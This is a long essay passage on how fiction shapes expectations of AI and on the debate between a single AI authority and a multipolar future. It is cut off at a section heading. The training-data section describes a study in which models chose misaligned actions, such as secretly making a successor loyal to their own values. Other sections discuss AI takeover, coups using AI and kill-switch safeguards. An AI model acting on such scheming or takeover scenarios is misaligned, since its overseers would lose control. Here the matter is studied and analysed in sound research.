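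This is plausible, but the support for it comes mostly from accounts of other technologies by people who took part in the debates about them, and those accounts are mainly about non-fiction. In 1954, for example, Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US atomic energy agency, promised that nuclear power would produce energy "too cheap to meter", and critics were still quoting him decades later. An inflated promise can evidently do lasting damage, but Strauss was an official making a forecast, so his case doesn't show that fiction has the same effect.

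The Royal Society acknowledges that its review is not a systematic survey of the research and that it concentrates on the UK. The review also dates from 2018, when hardly anyone had held a conversation with a capable AI. A great many people now have, so personal experience presumably shapes public expectations more than it did then, and films shape them less.

### What people say they expect

Two researchers from the same project, Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, also put the question to the public, together with Kate Coughlan of the BBC. *Scary Robots* (2019) reports their online survey of 1,078 people, weighted to represent the UK population. The researchers asked respondents who had heard of AI how they would describe it to a friend. Of the 622 people who answered, 42% gave a plausible description, such as computers that learn or make decisions, and 25% mentioned robots. The abstract says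 that 25% "thought it meant robots", which is a little strong, since someone can mention robots without believing that all AI takes that form. About 8% expressed anxiety, although the question had not asked for feelings, and 36 answers amounted to little more than "scary" or "creepy".

Cave and colleagues then showed people eight statements about what AI might do, four meant as hopes and four as fears.

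| What AI might do | Had heard this | Excited | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make daily life easier | 53% | 29% | 13% | 48% |
| Strengthen our military with smarter weapons | 30% | 17% | 34% | 42% |
| Make us over-reliant, and replace people in jobs and relationships | 55% | 8% | 51% | 35% |
| Enable computers to become more powerful than us | 44% | 7% | 45% | 30% |
| Let us live forever through better medicine | 19% | 25% | 21% | 19% |
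| Please us so well that we prefer it to human company | 20% | 8% | 51% | 18% |
| Become the perfect friend | 16% | 11% | 30% | 18% |
| Make us more machine than human | 13% | 8% | 38% | 12% |

The statement about computers becoming more powerful than humans is the closest to the usual film plot, and the idea was already mainstream several years before ChatGPT was released. On a ten-point scale of likelihood, 30% of people gave it one of the top three scores and 16% gave it one of the bottom three. More than half had no firm view either way.

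How familiar a statement was only loosely matched how likely people thought it was, which suggests that they don't simply believe whatever they have heard. Fewer people had heard about smarter weapons than about computers overtaking us, yet more of them thought smarter weapons likely. Some must have found the idea convincing when they first met it in the survey. They may have reasoned from what armies usually do with new technology rather than from films.

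Only 14 people mentioned fiction, which Cave and colleagues consider too few for any conclusion. All the works people named were films or television series. Six people mentioned *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, two *The Terminator*, two *Star Trek*, one *I, Robot* and one *Star Wars*. The count for *A.I.* may not mean much, since the film's title is also the term people had to describe. The low total doesn't show that fiction had little influence, because Cave and colleagues had asked what AI was, and people often forget where they picked up an idea.

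The survey doesn't show whether people expected one AI or many. Cave and Dihal took its eight statements from their own catalogue of hopes and fears in Western stories, and the statement about power mentions only "computers". Someone who pictured a single machine running the planet would have given the same answer as someone who pictured millions of hostile household robots.

At least some of the public's anxiety about AI in 2019 concerned a small number of powerful humans. Roughly 62% of respondents felt unable to influence AI's development, and several pointed to big business when explaining why. "Companies will go ahead regardless of what the individual thinks," one wrote. Others named the government, or scientists who they felt never listen.

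The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025 for a more recent poll, mostly about what governments should do. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that three-quarters wanted strong regulation of AI development, with oversight more like that of medicines than industry self-regulation. A majority did not support developing human-level AI until it was proven safe and controllable.

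The institute campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, so its choice of questions calls for some caution. The results also can't show whether opinion has changed since the British survey, because that survey covered another country and asked about other things. And people may want strong regulation whichever future they expect. One person may want it to prevent a single superintelligence from taking over, and another to make sure that the owners of a million delivery robots carry insurance.

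### Voting on twelve futures

In *Superintelligence survey*, Tegmark (2017) asked the public whether they wanted superintelligence, who should be in control if it arrived, and which of the twelve scenarios in *Life 3.0* they preferred. By the time he published the page, 14,866 people had answered.

Tegmark's respondents were volunteers. He ran the survey alongside his book, on the website of the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, and most of those who took part were presumably already interested in superintelligence. Collecting more answers in the same way would not have removed this bias. The British survey of 1,078 people is therefore a better guide to public opinion, even though Tegmark's had nearly fourteen times as many respondents.

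The list of options causes trouble too. Going by Conn's one-line summaries, the scenarios fall into these groups:

| Where the superintelligence is | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| One AI, ruling, guarding or confined | Benevolent dictator, protector god, gatekeeper, zookeeper, enslaved god |
| Several superintelligences living alongside humans | Libertarian utopia |
| AI that removes or replaces humans | Conquerors, descendants |
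| None, or none mentioned | Egalitarian utopia, 1984, reversion, self-destruction |

The "protector god" has as much power as the "benevolent dictator", but it intervenes only in ways that let people feel in control, and it hides so well that many doubt it exists. The "conquerors" get rid of humans because they see them as a threat, a nuisance or a waste of resources. The "descendants" also replace humans, but so gracefully that people feel like proud parents of a cleverer child. In "reversion", humanity goes back to living rather like the Amish, and in "self-destruction", it wipes itself out before anyone builds a superintelligence.

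People who wanted to live among many superintelligences had only one scenario to vote for, and it came with a particular view of property rights. The "egalitarian utopia" abolishes property, but its inhabitants are humans, cyborgs and uploaded minds. People who wanted a single AI to look after them could choose between a strict one, a discreet one and one that mostly leaves everybody alone, so they would split their votes. The scenario with the most votes might therefore belong to the less popular of the two futures.

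A more useful poll would ask a representative sample separate questions about how many AIs they expect, who would control them and what rights humans would keep. Neither Tegmark nor Cave and colleagues did this, so their results can't show whether the public leans towards one superintelligence or a society of many.

### Do films change anyone's mind?

Political scientists have found a good test case in autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners for a ban call them "killer robots", and supporters of the weapons accuse the campaigners of using Hollywood to frighten the public.

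Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young, of the University of Massachusetts at Amherst, tested this accusation and described the results on the political science site Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans what they thought of such weapons, and which of a list of popular science fiction films and series they had seen. They asked half the sample about the films first, so that those people would have film robots in mind when they gave their opinions. Carpenter and Young also checked whether the phrase "killer robots" made people more hostile than a neutral description did.

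Neither the phrase nor the order of the questions had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. This matched an earlier American poll that Carpenter had discussed on the blog Duck of Minerva. People in that poll supported a campaign against the weapons equally whether or not its name included "killer robots", although the name did seem to affect press coverage. She concluded that people were afraid of the weapons themselves and that the label did not add to their fear.

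People who had seen a lot of science fiction were the exception. They were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons, and their opposition was even stronger if they had answered the film questions first. This happened only among the keenest viewers, and the account on Good Authority does not give the size of the effect.

The link between watching and opposition is only a correlation, and fans of the films may differ from other people in age, politics or other ways. The effect of the reminder is better evidence, because Carpenter and Young controlled who got which questions first. But they found no effect in the full sample of 1,000 and only then found one in a small subgroup, and results like that quite often disappear when somebody repeats the experiment.

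Reminding people of a film is also a limited test of its influence. A survey question about *The Terminator* may remind a respondent of a film he first saw at fourteen, but any effect it had on his view of machines would have happened long ago. If nearly every American has absorbed the idea of killer robots from the surrounding culture, both halves of the sample have been exposed to it, and comparing them won't show its effect. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that campaigners can't stir up fear merely by alluding to films, but much weaker evidence about the effect of growing up with them.

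Carpenter and Young conclude that Americans oppose these weapons mainly because of legitimate fears about the weapons themselves. As support, they point out that few people mentioned science fiction when explaining their views and most gave moral or tactical reasons. These may well be the real reasons, but a person whose instincts come partly from films would probably give moral reasons too.

In a more direct test, the psychologist Markus Appel and his co-authors showed some people a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role and showed others a different film. The researchers took measurements at two points. Those who saw the robot film came away with a clearer understanding of humanoid robots. People with a clearer understanding also tended to connect such robots more closely with themselves. The film caused the first result, but the second is a correlation among the viewers.

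Appel and his co-authors think science fiction gives meaning to new technologies that would otherwise be disconcerting. On this view, a robot film can make robots seem less strange even if it doesn't portray them favourably. Surveys on other technologies fit this quite well. People who watch a lot of science fiction often view gene editing, therapeutic cloning and even AI more favourably than average, although these technologies tend to turn out badly on screen. Fans who favour AI in general may still oppose arming it.

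None of this shows whether stories make people expect one AI or many, which neither Carpenter and Young nor Appel set out to answer. To find out, researchers could show one group a film about a single ruling machine and another group a film with thousands of separately owned robots, then ask both groups, preferably some months later, how they expect the future to look.

### From stories to real machines

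Individual cases of fiction influencing technology are easy to find. For instance, the gesture-controlled screens in *Minority Report* (2002) encouraged people to build real ones. It is much harder to say how often this happens, or whether the engineers would have had the same idea anyway.

Research presented at the Royal Society's third workshop suggested that science fiction had a significant influence on AI researchers. The work was qualitative, and the review called for a large survey to measure the influence on researchers' choice of career, their research and their ethical thinking. That call shows how little quantitative evidence there was in 2018. A researcher who entered the field because of a favourite novel also isn't necessarily trying to build the machine in it.

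The evidence on policy has a similar weakness. Carpenter, in *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus*, writes that scholars often assert a link between popular culture and global policy but rarely study it empirically. She interviewed leading figures in the campaign against autonomous weapons and took part in some of its main events. This is a good way to learn how campaigners use stories, but it can't show what policy would have been without those stories.

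Stories can also have a good influence. Some participants in the Royal Society's workshop on earlier technologies thought that frightening visions of nuclear power had done some good by encouraging the people who worked on it to take safety seriously from early on.

### Stories as training data

Stories can also influence an AI system through its training data, not only through the engineers who build it. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, first learns to predict text in a stage called pretraining, using hundreds of billions of words or more, mostly from the web. This text includes film plots, fan arguments about HAL 9000 (the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*), and research papers about how an AI might deceive its makers. Developers later tell the model that it is an AI assistant. To continue the text, the model then has to predict what an AI assistant would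 say or do, and it bases that prediction almost entirely on what people have written about AIs.

If the AIs in a model's training text mostly scheme against humans, scheming may be the most likely continuation. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. It could happen even if the model had no grievance against humans, or no wishes at all.

To test this, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of the same model from scratch for *Alignment Pretraining*, varying only the text about AI. The first version learned from ordinary web text. For the second, they used a list of terms to filter out most discussion of AI and of hostile non-human minds such as HAL. This removed about 9% of the pretraining data, which they replaced with more of the remaining text. The other two versions learned from the ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, about 1% of the total,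 that described AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs behaved badly in one version's documents and well in the other's.

Tice and colleagues then gave each version thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, the AI is designing its own successor. It can make the successor faithful to the goals that the developers specified, or it can secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. The percentages are the share of misaligned choices:

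| Training text | Scenarios that matched the artificial documents | Scenarios held back from them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about aligned AIs | 9% | 6% |

The matched scenarios were a rather easy test, because the researchers had produced nearly 3,000 documents of each kind for each scenario. The scenarios in the last column are more informative because no artificial documents covered them. In those scenarios, text about well-behaved AIs still cut misaligned choices from 40% to 6%, while text about badly behaved AIs made no difference.

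A model choosing at random between two options would pick the misaligned one half the time. The scores of 45% and 51% are both close to that, so the rise between them may mean only that a small model was guessing slightly differently. The fall to 9% is far too large for guessing to explain. Filtering also helped, which suggests that ordinary writing about AI pushes models somewhat in the wrong direction, but good examples helped much more.

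What a model learns early in training can persist through the further training meant to make commercial models helpful and safe. Tice and colleagues put all four versions through a simple form of this further training, then instructed them to be helpful, harmless and honest. The version trained on ordinary text still made the misaligned choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the version trained with extra text about aligned AIs.

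The version trained on extra text about misaligned AIs ended up less misaligned than the ordinary one. This doesn't fit the simple view that stories about evil AI produce evil AI. Tice and colleagues suggest that later training may correct bad behaviour more easily if the model has already been trained on many examples of it. They also found that hostile text could have a lasting bad effect when they added it late in pretraining, so the order of the training text seems to matter. They admit that they can't fully explain the pattern.

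These results come from models with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and the most capable models are far larger. Tice and colleagues had the resources to train each version only once, and their later training left out the reinforcement learning that big developers now use. Choosing between two answers is also very different from taking action, and the researchers warn against treating their method as enough to make a system safe. In one of their tests, the extra text about aligned AIs did not prevent models from becoming broadly misaligned after training on a narrow set of unsafe examples.

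The experiment also doesn't show how much of the effect is due to fiction. The artificial documents included science fiction passages and film plots, but also research papers, news articles and textbook chapters. The filter was just as broad, and removed text about HAL along with the technical literature on deceptive AI. Safety researchers have quite possibly done more than novelists to teach models what a treacherous AI would do. To isolate the effect of fiction, researchers would have to train models on collections of text that differed only in their fiction.

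For now, there is little reason to ask writers to make their fictional AIs nicer. Adding good examples to the training data did far more than removing text, and many of those examples described an AI that considered a misaligned action and then decided against it. A novel about a machine that could seize power, thinks it over and declines might be better training material than one in which the question never comes up.

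If stories do shape models, this matters especially for the distributed future. Competing companies train their models on much the same web data, so even robots that run different models could have picked up the same bad habit from the same films and papers, although differences in later training might prevent this. We also don't know whether stories in which machines join forces, as they do in *Colossus*, make real models more likely to do so. Tice and colleagues tested one model at a time with one question at a time, and finding out would require testing several models working together.

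## The case for a single authority

In novels and films such as Colossus, people who put one machine in charge of the world usually regret it. Most people who see merit in a single authority want something less dramatic, an institution that can make rivals keep an agreement. Hardly any of them support it without reservation. Bostrom, who has probably done more than anyone to develop the argument, thinks such an authority, which he calls a singleton, could be good, bad or neutral, and he considers a bad one a major risk.

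### Agreements that rivals can't keep

Singletons can be very different from one another, but in Bostrom's view they can all solve global coordination problems. In these problems, everyone would be better off if everyone held back, yet each party does better by going ahead. Suppose two states could each build an army of autonomous drones. Both would prefer that neither did, because the armies are expensive and dangerous. But if one state builds an army, the other is safer with its own, and if one doesn't, the other gains an advantage by building, so both build. They could sign a treaty, but each would have a reason to cheat, and no higher authority could stop them.

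An authority over both states could ban the drones and inspect the factories. Bostrom applies this reasoning to arms races, which waste money even if no war follows, and to a future race to colonise space, in which competitors might burn up resources that everybody could have put to better use. He also argues that a singleton could limit inequality. A single state or small group might get superintelligence first and take enormous resources from everyone else, perhaps becoming a singleton in the process. A singleton that people had set up beforehand could have shared the gains more fairly, which is a reason to create one before anybody has a decisive lead.

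The Cold War is the obvious test case. As Bostrom notes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the superpowers' arsenals peaked at about 70,000 nuclear warheads, and both sides accepted that the danger was real. Scrapping most of the weapons would have made everyone safer and could have saved more than ten trillion dollars, but decades of effort produced only limited disarmament.

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and only nine states have any. Bostrom attributes this partly to treaties and anti-proliferation work. Rivals can evidently manage at least one terrible technology without a common ruler, though not very well. The case for a single authority is therefore much stronger if there are technologies that rivals could not manage at all.

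### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck rather than wise policy.

Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some glass and a piece of metal had been enough. Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, which would have spread the secret. If the government had closed every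 physics department, the dismissed physicists would have wondered why, and some would have guessed right. Before long, any inventive science student could have destroyed a city, and among billions of people a few hundred would have wanted to.

The vulnerable world hypothesis, which generalises from this example, is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has left what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP lasting over a decade.

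The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it is now, and it has three features. States can't watch people closely enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something illegal. Nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security is at stake. And people have a wide range of motives. Many follow their own interests, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if it badly harmed them.

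Easy nuclear weapons are only one way for such a world to come to grief. Bostrom distinguishes four:

| Type | Example | Who does the damage | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nuclear bombs anyone can make | A few destructive people | Policing that catches nearly every attempt |
| 2a | A nuclear first strike that is safe for the attacker | Powerful states that fear each other | An authority above states |
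| 2b | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Huge numbers of people, each doing slight harm | Rules that every state has to enforce |
| 0 | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | Well-meaning people who have miscalculated | More caution, if nobody else rushes in |

He then considers halting all technological development, but thinks this would be close to impossible and so harmful that he would count it as a catastrophe in itself. He does favour slowing down particularly dangerous technologies. Changing people's motives wouldn't achieve much either, because with some technologies a single destructive person would be enough to cause devastation. He suggests that halving the number of such people might reduce the risk from the first type by only 5% or 10%.

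This leaves policing and global governance. Bostrom imagines that effective policing might require everybody to wear a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send a constant feed to computers. AI software looks for suspicious behaviour and alerts a human officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone. He calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1% of world GDP. If one person with a homemade virus could kill billions, a single country that refused to watch its citizens would endanger all the others, however good its reasons, so someone would have to be able to compel it.

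Waiting until the danger is obvious may not be safe. A surveillance system of this kind would take years to build, while a blogger could publish a recipe for mass destruction in an afternoon. Bostrom therefore considers building the system early and leaving it mostly on standby, although he admits that this would make oppression more likely.

AI is on Bostrom's list of technologies that might produce something like a safe first strike. It also makes the tags affordable, since no state could hire enough people to watch everybody.

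This argument depends on the hypothesis being true. Bostrom regards that as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also says almost nothing about the drawbacks of surveillance and world government, and doesn't judge whether they would be worth it. The argument is weaker if defences keep up with weapons, because a cheap and reliable protection against a weapon would remove the vulnerability without surveillance. The authority he has in mind could be quite limited, since it would only have to prevent a handful of disasters and could leave everything else alone. But under the hypothesis it would not have to be fair, and a single superpower strong enough to impose a rescue plan on everyone else would be sufficient.

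### Time to be careful

Rivals may also take risks that none of them wants to take. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculations showed that it would not. Bostrom imagines that the calculations had instead shown a 1% chance that an explosion would kill everything on Earth, and that settling the question would have taken another ten years. The leaders of the Manhattan Project would presumably have wanted to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler wouldn't.

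If a company racing to build superintelligence suspects that its newest model is misaligned, it can stop and investigate, but a less careful competitor may then overtake it. A project without competitors could stop without that risk. The philosopher William MacAskill makes this point in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note for the research group Forethought. He thinks that even a short monopoly on AGI could be very useful, because the developer could pause for a few months at the most dangerous moments. It could also delay military uses and more easily protect its models from theft.

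A thought experiment in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a few months seem more valuable. If the events of the past century had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer an ultimatum. His brother Robert later wrote that with only a day to decide, they would probably have taken a much riskier course.

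A monopoly on AI development makes it possible to be careful, but the sole developer might still hurry for reasons of its own, such as an election or its director's ambitions. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent, because many of its scientists justified their work by the danger of a German bomb but carried on after Germany had lost the war. Getting the monopoly could also use up some of the time it was supposed to provide. MacAskill wants his project to pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, to put it decisively ahead. He accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, but thinks the extra control would be worth it.

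### Rule by AI and rule with AI

People who support a single authority may have either of two very different arrangements in mind. In one, an AI has the final say and no human can overrule it. In the other, humans have the final say and use AI to do most of the work of governing.

An AI ruler wouldn't take bribes, grow old or give jobs to relatives. If it were well aligned, it might be as unobtrusive as the machine Bostrom imagined. But its goals would have to be right before it took power, since nobody could correct them afterwards. Even a small mistake in them, like the one made by the inventor of Williamson's humanoids, could do lasting harm.

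Humans who rule with AI can change their minds, which makes small mistakes less serious. They can also be greedy, frightened or cruel, and obedient AI would not protect anyone from them. An AI that perfectly carries out its controllers' wishes can still be badly misaligned with everyone else it affects. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* therefore treats takeover by the humans who control superintelligence as a separate danger from takeover by AI.

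Humans might end up ruling in this way without planning to. In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), MacAskill and his colleague Rose Hadshar point out that whoever builds the first AGI has to decide whose instructions it will follow, and that the obvious choice is the project's own governing board. If an intelligence explosion followed, in which AI sped up AI research so much that years of progress took months or less, the board might soon control systems that could run nearly the whole economy, raise an army and disarm every other power. The board would then be a world government in practice, and it could share its power or keep it. Whether any project would get that far ahead is disputed, but MacAskill and Hadshar think the possibility is serious enough to plan for.

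MacAskill and Hadshar judge AI projects partly by how well they would govern. A company would govern badly, because its AGI would by default answer to the chief executive or the largest shareholders. A company is also the least likely to end up governing, since its government can monitor it and, if necessary, seize it. They prefer a group of democratic governments, with an agreement that expires.

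The two kinds of rule could be hard to tell apart in practice. A human board that relied on superintelligent advisers for all its information might be in much the same position as the World Co-ordinator in Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict", who holds office while machines make the decisions.

### Joint projects on paper

MacAskill and Hadshar modelled such a project on Intelsat, an international organisation that countries founded to set up and own a global satellite communications system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat is a closer match than the more commonly mentioned Manhattan Project or CERN, the European physics laboratory, because most uses of AGI will be commercial rather than military or scientific.

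MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" would have nine founding members. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are important to the supply of advanced chips. Members would invest in the project and ban all frontier training outside it. The project would hire one or more existing companies to build the AI.

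Under the Forethought plan, the United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI or whether to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founding members. The plan also has physical safeguards against the United States taking over. Half of the data centres would be in other countries, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches. If the technology allows it, each founding member would hold part of the encrypted model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and two-thirds of the members would have to agree to unlock them.

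Countries outside the project that agreed not to train frontier models would get cheap access to AI, a share of the equity and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. Those that refused would lose all AI-related trade. China could join, but not as a founder, because MacAskill assumes the United States would not accept it as one. He admits the list of founders is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to get any international control.

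MacAskill thinks the other members could persuade Washington to agree to this by sharing the cost, guaranteeing the supply of chips and, if necessary, threatening to withhold them. He thinks such threats would be more plausible if governments believed that superintelligence was close, and admits that they seem far-fetched otherwise. He calls the idea tentative, and his worries about it include slow bureaucracy and the concentration of power.

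Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes something closer to present arrangements. One or more companies would develop AGI under government regulation, and people and governments worldwide, including rival powers such as China, could buy shares. The host government could block dangerous products or halt development, but it would promise not to nationalise the company. Investors everywhere would have a stake in defending the company's property rights, which Bostrom trusts more than a hastily invented institution. In the version with a single company, governments would help "AGI Corp" get a big lead and let it buy up its competitors. He takes no position on whether one company is better than several, and he says elsewhere that he doesn't have "a very high level of conviction" in the model.

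Open global investment would favour the rich, but Bostrom argues that a national project could be even less equal. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. Worldwide share ownership has a Gini coefficient of perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. A project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score about 0.96, because it would exclude almost 96% of humanity.

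This point is fair about money but weaker about power. In Bostrom's hypothetical example, each ordinary share carries one vote, and each share in a special class, which might go to the founders, carries 1,000. If the founders held 1% of all shares, all in the special class, and the public held the rest as ordinary shares, the founders would have about 91% of the votes. Bostrom would like votes to be widespread too, but one person can still control a company with millions of owners around the world.

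### One basket

The oldest objection to a world government is that nobody can escape a bad one. Bostrom states it as clearly as any of his critics. When one state among many ruins its economy, its neighbours overtake it. Some of its people leave, ideas come in from abroad, and reformers can point to a country where life is better. In extreme cases, other states invade. None of this can happen under a world government, because there are no other states.

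A single project may also have more ways to fail. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* warns that it would attract every spy and extortionist in the world, and would probably put less effort into testing its AI for deception than many independent groups combined.

Bostrom replies that a good singleton could deliberately keep a variety of societies within it, so that people could still compare them, copy from them and move between them. This helps with honest mistakes, such as a bad economic policy that one region tries and others avoid. It helps much less against a bad ruler, who can abolish the variety. A second reply is that a world of many powers can also fail completely. If nuclear weapons or their biological equivalent turn out to be easy to make, having 200 governments is no protection, because the disaster would not stop at a border. The disagreement is therefore about how likely each kind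 of world is to fail completely.

### Values that outlast their authors

Tyrannies have usually ended, if only because tyrants die. Their successors have different ideas, officials lose faith in the ideology, and children don't believe quite what their parents did. Advanced AI could stop much of this drift. A ruler could write goals into a system that can run forever, keep exact copies to check it against, and have it supervise every later generation of officials and machines. With no foreign power to interfere, the values of a few people in one decade might last indefinitely. This could be a disaster even if the values weren't monstrous. If people in 1800 had been able to make their moral views permanent, most of the moral progress since then would never have happened.

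Some supporters of an early lead see lock-in as an opportunity. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* mentions that some people favour a single power because the United States might now be able to lock in Enlightenment values around the world. Locking them in seems inconsistent with the Enlightenment itself, whose thinkers spent much of their time attacking beliefs that authorities had declared settled.

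Forethought responds by making the first arrangement temporary. MacAskill's draft treaty requires members to agree on a permanent arrangement within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first, when much better AI advisers could help them. Intelsat, which also began under an interim agreement, is a partial precedent, but its members could not use their satellites to stay in charge. A board that controlled superintelligence might be able to, and the treaty would expire when its members had the most to lose by keeping their word. Having several governments on the board should help, since each has reason to fear being cheated by the others. MacAskill and Hadshar also want to fix each country's voting share, because otherwise a country that could create digital citizens at will might outvote all the others.

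### Coups without soldiers

Every dictator has needed people to drive the tanks, open the letters, run the prisons and collect the taxes, and these people can refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow and detained President Gorbachev. Their coup collapsed within three days, partly because members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the parliament building where Boris Yeltsin was holding out.

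AI could remove this protection. Drones and robots could replace the soldiers, and software could replace the censors, informers and clerks. Unlike the officers in Moscow, these systems would have no relatives in the crowd and no reason to worry about a trial later. Whoever controlled them would need very few willing accomplices, perhaps only the people able to change the systems' instructions. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) briefly warn that automating the main functions of the state could reduce the human support anyone needs to seize or keep power. They add that people with secret or privileged access to the best models might use them to manipulate important decision-makers.

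A central project would make this worse in some ways. It would put the most capable systems in one place and, if it resembled the Manhattan Project, surround them with secrecy. Bostrom points out that only a few members of Congress knew the project existed, and that Harry Truman, then vice-president, didn't learn of it until Roosevelt died. Ultimate power would also attract people who badly want it. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* suggests that competition to run such an organisation would often favour the ruthless.

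The safeguards in the Forethought plan are meant for this problem. No single government could unlock the stored weights, and any founder could shut down the data centres. This would seriously hinder an American president who wanted to take over the project. It would do less to stop a small group inside the project or its contractor, because the staff who run the working copy of the model might alter it without unlocking the stored weights. Developers could also train AI systems to refuse illegal orders, as some soldiers do, but this works only if the plotters can't retrain the systems.

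Supporters of a single authority can also say, correctly, that AI makes coups easier in every country, not only in a world state. Still, other countries can oppose a dictator who controls only one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the chip industry across democratic countries, and ensuring that many parties keep access to frontier AI. The first recommendation fits well with a joint project, but the second is hard to combine with a monopoly.

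### Striking first

A country that expects a rival to become all-powerful soon has a strong reason to act first. Chan and colleagues warn that if a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, its rivals might threaten or take pre-emptive action. MacAskill and Hadshar mention stealing model weights, cutting corners on safety and attacking data centres. An attempt to create a singleton could therefore start the kind of war that a singleton is supposed to prevent. This situation would be close to what Bostrom calls a type 2a vulnerability, in which powerful states have an incentive to do something catastrophic.

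The usual reply is to give outsiders less reason to attack. The Forethought plan would give them equity, cheap AI and a guarantee of their sovereignty, and open global investment would let them buy shares and voting rights. Bostrom observes that trying to prevent a singleton can also be costly and risky, and a government considering an attack on another nuclear power's data centres would presumably be aware of those risks.

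Sharing the profits might well satisfy a country worried mainly about poverty, but it does less to reassure one worried about being defenceless. Once a project can disarm every other military, outsiders have no way to make it keep its promises, and in MacAskill's plan only the founding members have kill switches. China could hold shares and still depend entirely on the project's goodwill. A government that doubted the project's promises would do best to attack early, while it could still succeed.

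## The case for a society of many AIs and humans

Governments would have much less reason to strike first if no AI project could get far enough ahead to disarm them. This is one attraction of a society of many AIs, in which nobody has to trust a board or a machine with power that it can never lose. Supporters of such a society also make positive arguments for it, some from the nature of intelligence and others from engineering, computer security or contract law. A person can accept the case for better computer security and still strongly oppose giving robots bank accounts.

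### Thinking as a group activity

Evans and colleagues base their forecast on the claim that the great leaps in intelligence so far came from new ways of thinking together. They argue that primate intelligence grew with the size of the social group, language let each generation build on what the last one knew, and writing and law let institutions plan further ahead than any of their members. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand what the accounts did for the economy, so the system was in a sense cleverer than he was.

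They report something similar inside single AI models. The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B write out their working before they answer, and it often reads like an argument among several people who question and correct one another. Nobody trained them to do this, but the conversational style increases when developers reward a model only for accurate reasoning. The researchers also strengthened the style deliberately, and conclude from the results that it explains the models' advantage on hard problems.

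This is interesting evidence about reasoning but poor evidence about who will control AI, because the whole debate takes place inside one model with one owner. A single superintelligence that ran the planet could also hold excellent debates with itself.

A model's debate with critics it imagines may not be very good. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, point out that if a model's training data leave out some chemical interaction, the critics it imagines will generally miss it too. These two philosophers want teams of AIs that really differ. They rely partly on Hong and Page's 2004 mathematical result that a diverse group can be expected to beat a group of experts on a sufficiently difficult problem. The members use different methods and get stuck in different places, so one can carry on where another has stalled.

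Their best example is the peptic ulcer. For decades, doctors disagreed about whether stomach acid or bacteria caused it. An influential study in 1954 seemed to rule bacteria out, and research on them almost stopped. A few dissenters kept going, and in the 1980s they produced decisive evidence for bacteria. A more uniform profession might have dropped the idea for good. Singer and Garzino Demo think AI teams could sustain this kind of disagreement more easily than people do, because it causes no bad feeling among the AIs.

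Developers can make a team of AIs more diverse by adding randomness to its answers, assigning different roles to copies of one model, or using models with different training data and designs. The last method creates the most diversity, because models that work differently are least likely to make the same mistake. The popular "mixture of experts" design doesn't count as a team, because a single training process shapes all the experts.

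All of this concerns discovery, and a single company could follow the advice by training twenty very different models, letting them argue, and keeping the profits and the power. But the argument does weaken one reason to expect a singleton. If varied groups can solve problems that no single model can, a project that puts all its resources into one giant model will find it harder to get far ahead of everyone else.

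### Roles instead of virtue

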